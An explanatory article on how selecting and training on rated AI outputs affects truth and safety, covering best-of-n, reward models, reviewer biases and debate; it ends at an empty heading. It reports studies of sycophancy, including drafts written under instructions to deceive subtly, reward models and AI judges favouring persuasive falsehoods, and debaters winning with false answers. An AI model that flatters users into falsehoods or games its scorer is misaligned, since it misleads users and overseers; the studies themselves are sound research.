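# Whether selecting among candidate AI outputs favours true and safe answers

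## How candidates are drawn, scored and selected

Language models choose each word partly at random, so the same model gives different answers to the same question. Developers have a model write several answers, then rate each one and show the user only the one with the highest rating. They also train models on such ratings so that highly rated answers become more common. Both practices tend to raise the ratings, but whether they make the answers truer or safer depends on what the ratings measure.

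Suppose a user writes: "We only use ten percent of our brains, so how do I train the other ninety?" The premise is a popular misconception. The model drafts eight answers. Five point out the mistake, and three go along with it and suggest exercises. A scorer gives each draft a number, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Is that draft more likely to be true than one picked at random?

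A random pick corrects the user five times in eight. If the scorer gives higher numbers to corrections, the user gets a correction, but if it gives higher numbers to answers that look helpful, the user gets the exercises whenever they look more helpful than the correction. If the scorer favours the exercises strongly enough, the system is almost always wrong on this question, even though the model alone is right most of the time. Researchers call this failure sycophancy, which means agreeing with what the user believes even when it is false.

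A *candidate* is one of several answers that a model produces to the same prompt. The *base model* is the model that writes the candidates, before any selection or further training on ratings. Here it can be a finished chatbot, although many papers use the term only for a model fresh from pre-training. A *scorer* rates the candidates. It can be a person, a set of software tests, a second language model instructed to judge, or a *reward model*, which developers train on comparisons to predict which answer reviewers prefer. Papers often call a scorer that judges correctness a *verifier*.

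*Ground truth* is the independent standard for checking the selected answers, such as the findings of neuroscience for the brain question or a hidden set of tests for a programming task. Independence matters because an AI judge that grades the answer it picked will almost certainly give it a high grade. Ground truth can also have faults. For example, a badly written test can reject good code.

*Coverage* is the probability that at least one of n candidates is correct. Papers also call it pass@n, or "oracle" accuracy because a selector would reach it by picking a correct candidate whenever there is one. If each candidate is correct with probability p, independently of the others, coverage on that prompt is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the brain question, where p is 5/8 and n is 8, this gives coverage above 99.9%.

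Two models with the same average accuracy can differ widely in how much they gain from selection. A model with a 60% chance of being right on every question reaches 99.9% coverage with eight drafts. If a second model always answers the same 60% of questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong, its coverage stays at 60% however many drafts it writes. No scorer can improve its accuracy, because its drafts for each question are either all right or all wrong.

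### Best-of-n and how a score comes about

The simplest selection method is *best-of-n*: draw n candidates and return the one with the highest score. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, write it down as follows. Given a prompt x, the model produces independent answers y₁, …, yₙ. The scorer computes r(x, yᵢ) for each, and the system returns

y* = the yᵢ with the largest r(x, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, n.

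Only the order of the scores matters. The method always returns a draft, so if all eight are wrong, the user gets a wrong draft with a good score.

Jacobson and colleagues convert each score into the share of fresh drafts that would score lower, a number from 0 to 1. Assuming no ties, the best of n drafts averages n/(n + 1) on this scale, which is 0.5 for a single draft, 0.89 for eight and 0.94 for sixteen. These averages are the same for every scorer, even one that counts commas. A higher score after selection is therefore not evidence of better answers, because picking the highest-scoring draft raises the score whatever the scorer measures.

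In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) use a language model as the scorer. They show it a task and two attempts at it, and ask for a correctness rating on a twenty-level scale. An ordinary AI judge would report the single most likely level, which produced ties in about 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of long command-line tasks. Kwok and colleagues instead average the levels, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. They do this for three separate criteria (whether the attempt meets the specification, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs show errors), repeat the scoring eight times, and average all the results. A tournament among the candidates then decides the winner.

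Averaging a judge's repeated readings is common, and *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) defines a candidate's score this way. Kwok and colleagues point out that repetition reduces random error but not bias. If a judge slightly favours agreeable answers, its average score will favour them more consistently after enough readings.

Competing attempts can receive very close scores. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which proposes a competing method, applied this scoring scheme to 180 attempts at 36 command-line tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, 139 of the 180 scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. The median gap between the best and second-best attempt at a task was 0.049, and in 14 tasks it was below 0.02. With gaps this small, noise in the judge's scores can easily determine which attempt is selected. Small gaps do no harm if the ranking is still right, or if the top two attempts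 are both correct, as they sometimes are.

### Other ways to use ratings

*Reranking* sorts an existing list of answers by score. Best-of-n is the special case in which one model wrote every answer and the user sees only the top one. The list can also combine answers from different models. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, Kwok and colleagues took one attempt each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 and used their scorer to choose among the three.

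*Majority voting* needs no separate scorer. The system counts how many candidates give each answer and returns the most common one. In the brain example, the corrections win five to three, provided that somebody first sorts the drafts into those that accept the premise and those that reject it. Free-form answers rarely match word for word, so voting works best for multiple-choice questions and numerical problems. If the base model makes the same mistake in most of its drafts, voting selects the mistaken answer.

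Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) compares voting with a learned scoring model on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% when the scoring model chose among its answers, using computation equal to 256 samples per question. The scoring model kept improving results after voting levelled off.

None of these methods changes the model's weights, the internal numbers learned in training, so if the brain question is asked again, the base model will write much the same mix of drafts. *Preference-based training* does change the weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard form. Reviewers first compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The developers then adjust the language model's weights to make high-reward answers more probable, with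 a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A shorter method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the weights using the comparisons directly.

The same scorer can rank candidates for a user and supervise the training of a later model. Best-of-n has to generate n drafts for every question, while the training is done once. Best-of-n also produces rejected drafts, and anyone with access to them can check whether any was truer than the answer selected. A trained model writes a single answer, so the only way to find out how the ratings changed the model is to compare it before and after training.

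### Preferred, persuasive, true, safe

The "best" answer can mean several things. A *preferred* answer is the one a reviewer picks from a pair. A *persuasive* answer convinces readers that its claims are true. A *true* answer matches the ground truth, and a *safe* answer does not contribute to serious harm.

These properties often occur together, but an answer can have some without the others. A warm, detailed programme of brain exercises may be preferred and persuasive, and is probably harmless, but it rests on a falsehood. Accurate instructions for making a poison are true but unsafe. A curt correction can be true and safe but fail to persuade anyone.

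A scorer tracks whichever property its makers trained it on or wrote it to check. Jacobson and colleagues note that a reward model may capture human preferences or measure correctness in mathematics and coding; the best-of-n formula is the same in both cases. Software tests can show that a program sorts a list correctly, but they don't check whether it also deletes the user's files unless someone wrote a test for that.

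Comparisons between answers are especially hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on chatbot answers. Someone asked who the president of South Africa is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The reviewer preferred the second answer, which was correct, as Ramaphosa had replaced Zuma in 2018. It was also longer and more courteous, and it included a caveat. The recorded preference does not show which of these features led the reviewer to choose it. A reward model trained on thousands of such pairs could learn to favour accuracy, length or caveats, and the preferred answer here had all three.

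A scorer that is good at picking safe answers can be much worse at picking accurate ones. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested over 100 scorers on separate sets of questions for factuality, safety and other skills. On the factuality and safety sets, the scorer had to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Among the leading scorers, the strongest on safety (a reward model from Skywork) chose correctly on 96.9% of safety questions and 76.7% of factuality questions. The strongest on factuality chose correctly on 87.2% of factuality questions and 91.3% of safety questions.

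Those percentages do not apply directly to ordinary use, because Malik and colleagues included answers with subtle planted errors. Two language models also had to agree on the factuality labels used as ground truth, and the researchers spot-checked them.

### Three numbers

To find out whether selection helps a particular system, one needs the accuracy of a random candidate, the accuracy of the selected candidate, and coverage. Random accuracy is what the system would achieve without a scorer, and coverage is the highest accuracy any scorer could achieve with the same pool of candidates. All three must be measured against ground truth, on the same prompts and candidates.

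The *share of attainable gain* puts the three together:

(selected accuracy − random accuracy) ÷ (coverage − random accuracy).

With a random accuracy of 60%, a selected accuracy of 72% and coverage of 84%, the scorer gained 12 of a possible 24 points, a share of one half. A perfect scorer would get 1, and random selection would get 0. If the selected answers had been right only 54% of the time, the share would be minus one quarter, and users would be better off with a random draft.

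Kwok and colleagues report all three numbers for two benchmarks. The last column is arithmetic from their figures.

| Benchmark and pool | Random candidate | Selected candidate | Coverage | Share of attainable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2, five attempts by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one attempt by each of three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

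The scorer helped in both cases but achieved less than half of the possible gain. The developers were testing their own method, and the first result rests on few tasks. Terminal-Bench V2 has 89, so a gain of 3.4 points is about three extra tasks, whereas a perfect scorer would have added roughly eight. In the second row, a random candidate is a random choice among three models. Using Claude Opus 4.5 every time would have scored 76.8%, which is 1.4 points less than the scorer achieved.

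Coverage also depends on the candidate pool. When Kwok and colleagues pooled attempts from the entire Terminal-Bench V2 leaderboard, coverage rose to 98.9%. A scorer's share on one pool is a poor guide to its share on another, because the wrong answers may be easier or harder to spot.

The same calculation works for safety, with "safe" in place of "correct". Coverage is usually uninformative for safety, because any model that sometimes declines a dangerous request will produce at least one safe candidate if it drafts enough of them. The other two numbers are more informative.

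### Where developers use selection

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries, then used it to pick summaries and to train the model that wrote them. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to rank solutions to school mathematics problems. The same year, Nakano and colleagues built WebGPT, which searched the web and could return whichever of 64 answers a reward model scored highest.

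Commercial systems now routinely generate answers in parallel. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI describes gpt-5-thinking-pro, a ChatGPT setting that runs parallel computation while answering. Google describes Gemini 3 Deep Think as exploring several hypotheses simultaneously. Instead of selecting one candidate, a model can also read several and write a new answer from them, which *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* calls aggregation. A system can also apply the score used for selection to unfinished solutions and drop the weak ones during generation.

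In programming tools, the selection step is visible to the user. Version 2.2 of the code editor Cursor added a judge that waits for all parallel agents to finish, picks one solution and attaches a comment explaining the choice. A good explanation could help the user catch a bad pick, but one that is merely convincing could make the mistake harder to notice.

The clearest description from a large developer is in the notes to the 2025 announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For its "high compute" result on SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic sampled multiple attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the tests visible in the software repository, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. Accuracy was 77.2% for single attempts, averaged over ten trials, and 82.0% with selection. All Hands AI, which develops the coding agent OpenHands, also filtered attempts with tests and then chose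 among them with a learned scorer. Its score rose from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five.

Both gains come from the tests and the scorer together, so neither shows how much the scorer contributed. Anthropic's notes also omit coverage, the share of issues on which at least one attempt was right, which makes the 4.8-point gain hard to judge. Selection captured about 62% of the attainable gain if coverage was 85%, but 27% if it was 95%. In the second case, a working patch was available but not chosen on most of the issues where selection could have helped.

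## What human and AI reviewers reward when they compare answers

Software tests can't check eight chatbot drafts about training the supposedly unused ninety percent of the brain, so developers ask people or another language model to compare them. A reviewer typically sees a prompt and two answers, and picks the better one. The setting varies widely, as three public datasets show. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from visitors to an open website, who usually compare answers from two different models. For Community Alignment, which was designed to study differences in values, annotators in five countries compared four answers at a time.

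A reviewer can quickly see whether an answer addresses the question, reads well and avoids contradicting itself. Checking a factual claim, such as the claim that people use only ten percent of their brains, takes prior knowledge or a search. Without either, the reviewer has to go by how the answers read. A comparison also has a winner even when both answers are false, and the recorded choice does not show whether the winning answer was true.

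*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on generated text, describes how vague instructions can lead annotators to judge a slightly different task from the intended one. It also warns that people who see a text on its own may rate it too highly because they don't think of better alternatives. Comparing answers side by side helps only if the pair includes a better alternative.

### Confident answers

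In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking and colleagues found that people's overall scores reflected many kinds of error but underweighted factual mistakes and inconsistency. The researchers also generated answers that varied in assertiveness, and people preferred the more assertive ones.

An assertive tone distorted the reviewers' error reports as well as their preferences, so asking reviewers to mark factual errors separately is a less useful remedy than it sounds. Hosking and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that training on preference scores makes models disproportionately assertive.

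### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

The best-known evidence that reviewers reward agreement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They began with 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. Each comparison became a number φᵢ, equal to +1 if answer A had more of the feature, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

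P(reviewer prefers A) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability, and the weight αᵢ measures how much feature i affects the choice when the answers are equal on all other features.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. A single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, although assertiveness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

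This shows that the human preferences in HH-RLHF favour agreement with users to some extent. But users are often right, and an answer can match their tastes or opinions without saying anything false. The regression accounts for truthfulness only as GPT-4 judged it.

Sharma and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which agreeing always meant endorsing a mistake. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight difficulty levels, using the probability that Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The ten-percent myth landed in level three. For each misconception they prepared three kinds of answer:

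- A bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right."
- A correction with an explanation, written by a language model.
- A sycophantic answer, written by the same model under instructions to deceive subtly. The researchers drew 4,096 drafts and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The model scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored explained corrections above sycophantic answers, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

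The 95% figure is weaker evidence of a preference for sycophancy than it looks, because it comes from comparing a polished paragraph with a single sentence. The reward model might have scored the paragraph higher whichever view it supported. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, since both answers gave reasons, although the researchers describe searching through 4,096 drafts only for the sycophantic answer.

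Crowdworkers compared the explained corrections with the sycophantic answers, with five people judging each pair and 1,330 judgements in total. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers did not select workers who held the misconceptions, and they told the workers not to look anything up. The experiment therefore measured how well non-experts resist a skilful falsehood using only what they already know.

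The list of misconceptions also had flaws. One of the harder items, that centrifugal force acts outwards on rotating objects, is correct in a rotating frame of reference. The researchers acknowledge that some of their statements may be true and recommend a larger, better-checked set.

### Picking from 4,096 drafts

A further test measured how well the Claude 2 reward model could pick out truthful answers from drafts by a model instructed to be sycophantic. For each misconception, the reward model chose the best of up to 4,096 drafts, and Claude 2 checked whether the chosen draft refuted the misconception. The researchers compared the reward model with an ideal selector that picks a truthful draft whenever one exists.

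Selection by the reward model reduced sycophancy overall but left many truthful drafts unused. On the hardest misconceptions, with all 4,096 drafts available, the reward model returned a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. The ideal selector did so about 25% of the time, when there was no truthful draft to choose. Coverage was therefore about 75% and selected accuracy about 25%, so the share of attainable gain was at most one third, and lower if random drafts were sometimes truthful.

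Sharma and colleagues also began the conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for factual accuracy and the assistant agreed. The same reward model then picked truthful drafts more often. The exchange contained no facts about the misconceptions, so some of the model's earlier errors must have come from its estimate of what the user wanted.

Selection favoured truth on two measures when the researchers drew up to 32 drafts from a version of Claude 1.3 without instructions to deceive. Although the Claude 2 reward model is sometimes fooled, the drafts it chose were less likely than a random draft to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or to repeat a wrong attribution of a poem.

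These results describe models from 2023, and assistants have changed a lot since. In *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) asked 22 models multiple-choice questions and added a confident claim, supposedly from an expert, that a wrong option was correct. GPT-4 adopted the wrong option on 80% of questions, and GPT-5 on 4%. This shows progress in how models answer, but not whether the people who compare answers have become harder to fool.

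### Deserved and undeserved agreement

Agreeing with a user is a fault only if the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took this into account in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, where they examined the datasets HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept those in which the user made at least one claim.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labelled each claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of four other types. It then scored each answer on a seven-point scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). An answer counted as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting, and as inappropriate pushback if it strongly challenged a valid one.

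Preferred answers were more agreeable on average, but the margins were small and many pairs were tied. The last two columns of the results table are calculated from Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures and cover only pairs in which exactly one answer had the fault.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Tied | Preferred answer less agreeable | How often reviewers chose the answer that wrongly agreed | How often reviewers chose the answer that wrongly pushed back |
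|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 50% | 39% |

The preference for agreement was often largest when agreement was warranted. For valid factual claims, the margin (the "more agreeable" share minus the "less agreeable" share) was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena, compared with overall margins of 10.6 and 8.6. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because annotators generally like agreement.

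The results in the last two columns are less reassuring. When only one of the two answers wrongly agreed with the user, reviewers chose it at least half the time in all three datasets. They did penalise answers that wrongly contradicted the user, especially in Chatbot Arena. A selector trained to imitate these choices would learn to reject answers that contradict a correct user, but the training would do almost nothing to make it favour answers that correct a mistaken one.

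Errors by the AI grader could account for part of this, because random mislabelling pulls such percentages towards 50%. Two other models regraded many of the HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena pairs. Any two graders gave the same verdict 71% to 78% of the time on whether an individual answer counted as inappropriate agreement, but only 54% to 61% of the time on which answer was more validating or whether the two were tied. All three graders still found a positive overall margin in every dataset, so the margin's direction is more certain than its size.

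The margins also varied widely by kind of claim. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin in favour of agreeable answers was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, meaning reviewers slightly preferred the less agreeable answers. Chatbot Arena reviewers also favoured correction by 3.5 points when a user with an invalid claim seemed open to disagreement.

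The two papers are compatible because their designs address different questions. Sharma and colleagues paired a correction with a carefully optimised falsehood in every comparison, so their experiment shows what can happen when a reviewer faces a persuasive wrong answer, but not how often reviewers face one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the comparisons that people actually made, but did not hold other qualities constant, so an agreeable answer may have won because it was longer or better organised. They also did not train a model on the data to see what it would learn.

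Reviewers may also object less to uncritical agreement than to flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people across three studies read conversations between a chatbot and someone else, then rate the chatbot. Of the three components of sycophancy the studies identified, readers viewed excitement favourably, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) unfavourably, and had mixed views of uncritical agreement. These readers had no stake in the conversations, whereas Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions.

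### AI judges

Using a language model as the reviewer makes comparisons cheap but introduces its own biases. The easiest to detect is a tendency to favour the answer in one position, either first or second. Researchers test for this by showing the model the same pair in both orders and counting how often its verdict changes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on only 65% of pairs under their default instructions.

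In *Judging the Judges*, Lin Shi and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test with 15 AI judges and more than 150,000 comparisons. The order of the answers affected verdicts more than chance would explain, and the size of the effect varied with the judge and the task. The effect was strongest when the two answers were close in quality, which is common in best-of-n because all the drafts come from one model. Developers can run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie. This removes the systematic advantage of one position but leaves those pairs undecided.

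Length is harder to deal with, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. To test whether AI judges reward length alone, Zheng and colleagues added reworded repetitions to lists in existing answers. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model judged the padded answer better in over 90% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in under 10%.

AI judges can also favour their own writing, but a model that picks its own answer may have written the better one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated bias from sound judgement by using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks with verifiable answers. Stronger models often favoured their own answers because those answers were correct. But when their answers were wrong, stronger models were more prone than weaker ones to favour them anyway. Having the judge reason at length before its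 verdict reduced this tendency.

A judge's instructions can favour agreement without anyone intending it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony. Their request did not mention sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric penalised answers that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

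The researchers picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. When they repeated the work with 20 random values, the effects went in both directions. The result is a reason to read a rubric closely before using it, but it does not show how often ordinary rubrics go wrong.

### Better-equipped reviewers

The simplest improvement is to use reviewers who know the subject, or to give reviewers time and sources. Sharma and colleagues withheld sources from their crowdworkers to imitate cases where the model has more information than the person checking it. Their results therefore support giving reviewers sources, but do not measure how much this would help.

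Taking a majority vote among several reviewers per pair helps when most of them are right, but it makes a widely shared mistake look more certain. If each of five reviewers independently has a 70% chance of picking the correction, the majority picks it 84% of the time. For a harder misconception, where each has a 40% chance, the majority picks it 32% of the time.

Working conditions may also lead reviewers to make the same mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that sustained strain during annotation changes what reviewers reward. Because colleagues work under the same conditions, their judgements could shift together, and the usual check of whether reviewers agree would not reveal the change. The paper offers a framework for detecting the effect but does not establish its size.

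Whether reviewers write the prompts themselves may also matter. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests two reasons why a reviewer might prefer agreement to truth. The agreeing answer may seem kinder, or the reviewer may share the prompt's misconception and choose the answer that matches it. The second reason should matter most when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. Someone who asks how to train the unused ninety percent of their brain probably believes that ninety percent is unused, while another reviewer may not.

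Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that having different people write the prompts and judge the answers would produce less sycophantic reward models and assistants, but they have not tested this. The large margin for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, fits the idea, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to settle it. Separate reviewers would not fully solve the problem, because Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers had not written the prompts and still sometimes chose the falsehood.

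Testing the conjecture requires a way to measure the bias. Shapira and colleagues take every pair made up of one agreeing and one correcting answer to the same mistaken prompt. If P is the probability that reviewers prefer the agreeing answer, the bias is the average of

log(P ÷ (1 − P)),

with pairs weighted by how often the base model would produce them. A positive average means a bias towards agreement, and a negative one means a bias towards correction.

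The average log-odds that reviewers prefer the agreeing answer can favour correction even when agreement wins most pairs. Suppose that in nine out of ten equally common pairs, 60% of reviewers prefer the agreeing answer, and in the tenth, 99% prefer the correction. The average is about −0.09, a slight bias towards correction, because the one strong preference for correction outweighs the nine mild preferences for agreement.

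Developers can also change the mix of comparisons after collecting them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking comparisons involving valid claims separately from those involving invalid ones, then reweighting the data so that it does not favour agreement when users need correcting. This requires a person or model to label the claims accurately.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge who knows less than the systems do decides between them. The hope is that an opposing debater can expose a falsehood that the judge would miss alone.

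In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues tested whether debate helps judges choose correct answers to questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not. Each debater defended one of two answers, only one of which was correct, and could quote passages that software checked against the text. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

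The debaters also wrote several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. This is best-of-n selection scored on persuasiveness rather than truth, yet judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

A likely explanation is that both sides got the same help, and the side with the correct answer could use it better, by quoting the story in its favour and pointing out where the other side had misread it. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, optimised only the falsehood, and the correction could not include a reply to it.

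In earlier work from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave readers written arguments for two competing answers to difficult reading questions. The arguments did not make readers more accurate, even when each side could respond to the other once. Humans wrote the arguments, and readers could not question either side, so the exchange was much more limited than in Khan and colleagues' debates.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, programming and logic, with weaker language models as judges. Debate worked better than having a single adviser argue for a randomly assigned answer. It also worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the judge could not see the text under discussion. Results were mixed on tasks where the judge and debaters had the same information, so much of the benefit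 in the story experiments may have come from debaters quoting text that the judge could not see.

A persuasive debater can also win with a falsehood. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Mahak Agarwal and Divyam Khanna (2025) had one model defend a true answer and another defend a false one in a single exchange. The AI judge often chose the false answer, sometimes with high confidence. Neither side had a source the judge could check.

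Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had human judges assess claims about COVID-19, on which many already had firm views. The judges were more accurate after a debate between two AI advisers than after a discussion with one. Judges whose beliefs matched mainstream science improved the most. Sceptical judges improved less, even though they had more mistaken beliefs to correct.

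## Building a reward model and testing it for errors

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They replace its final layer, which assigns a probability to every possible next word, with one that outputs a single score for an answer to a given prompt.

The training data don't contain the right score for any answer, only which of two answers won. To get from wins to scores, most developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the *Bradley-Terry model* predicts

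P(reviewers prefer y₁ to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) ÷ [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))].

This equals σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with the same σ as in the regression on HH-RLHF, so the probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Suppose a draft that corrects the ten-percent myth scores 2.4 and a draft that offers brain exercises scores 1.4. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that reviewers will choose the correction 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

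During training, each recorded comparison produces a penalty, called the loss:

loss = log(1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen))).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reviewer's choice. In the example, it is 0.31 if the reviewer chose the correction and 1.31 if the reviewer chose the exercises. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. If reviewers split 73 to 27 over a pair, the average is lowest when the gap between the two scores is 1, because a wider gap raises the total loss on the 27 choices by more than it lowers the total on the 73. A large gap therefore means the model predicts that nearly all reviewers will agree, and does not measure how much more accurate one answer is.

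Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave all the reward model's predictions unchanged. Best-of-n would still pick the same answer, because it compares answers to the same prompt. But a rule such as "show nothing that scores below 2" would be unreliable, because the same score can mean different things for different prompts.

### What the comparisons leave open

A very simple reward model might give an answer *a* points for being accurate and *b* points for being long. Suppose every comparison in its training data pairs a long, accurate answer with a short, inaccurate one, and reviewers choose the long, accurate one 73% of the time. The best fit requires *a* + *b* = 1, but the loss is the same whether the model gives the whole point for accuracy, the whole point for length, or half a point for each.

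The split between accuracy (a) and length (b) matters when reviewers compare a short true answer with a long false one, because the gap in favour of the true answer is then a − b. The model predicts that reviewers will prefer the true answer 73% of the time if the whole point is on accuracy, and 27% of the time if it is on length. Collecting a million more comparisons of the original kind would not show which split is right.

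Real data are less extreme, but Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that features such as length often carry some information about quality. A reward model can learn to reward any feature that tends to appear in winning answers, whether or not reviewers cared about it. It would also learn the reviewers' own biases, even from perfectly varied data.

### Benchmarks

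Benchmarks are an easy way to test a reward model on answers whose quality researchers already know. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six sets. The sets cover factuality (475 prompts), safety (450), mathematics, staying on topic, following precise instructions such as "answer without the letter u", and questions with several right answers. For a question like "Name a color of the rainbow", a good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, without strongly favouring one correct colour over the others.

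About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 came from real users' conversations and were previously unpublished, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower on it than on the first RewardBench.

The overall score is a plain average of the six sets, so it can hide a weakness in factuality. Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models and found that the choice of comparisons shifted the balance between factuality and safety. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Tulu, a public collection of comparisons, it scored 75.4% on factuality and 86.7% on safety. When they trained it on Skywork instead, another public collection, it scored 62.5% and 92.0%. All five starting models of about this size did better on factuality with Tulu and better on safety with Skywork.

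The safety figures warrant some caution because each item has one answer that declines the request and three that comply, so a scorer that favoured every refusal would do very well.

Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 predicts how well it selects among candidates. They had one language model write 16 candidates for each prompt in seven other tests, covering mathematics, programming, factual recall and general chat, and took the candidates that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's average on RewardBench 2 and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. Of the benchmark's six sets, factuality was the most predictive.

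The correlation is strong, but the 113 models ranged widely in quality, so it mostly shows that the benchmark separates good reward models from bad ones. It is weaker evidence that a model scoring 80 will select better answers than one scoring 78.

Benchmark scores were less closely related to chatbot quality in preference-based training. In 17 training runs, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chatbots. Some of the highest-scoring reward models helped little because they had started from a different model than the chatbot being trained.

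A benchmark also has to match the task. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 8,576 prompts about ten cultures, covering everyday knowledge, values, safety and language. They ranked 20 reward models by their scores on it, then by how well each model picked from 16 candidates on three other tests of cultural knowledge. The two rankings agreed closely. Rankings from M-RewardBench, a translation of the first RewardBench into other languages, agreed only weakly with how well the models picked.

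Some of that agreement may reflect the preferences of GPT-4o, which helped write the benchmark's questions and graded the selected answers on two of the three tests. Even so, a translated general benchmark was clearly a poor substitute for questions about the cultures themselves.

Zhang and colleagues then edited answers to find out what drove the scores. One edit changed the cultural content. Other, more superficial edits removed the name of the culture, switched the language or rephrased the sentences. The best reward models' scores changed most when the content changed, but weaker models' scores changed more with the superficial edits.

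### Five reward models under controlled changes

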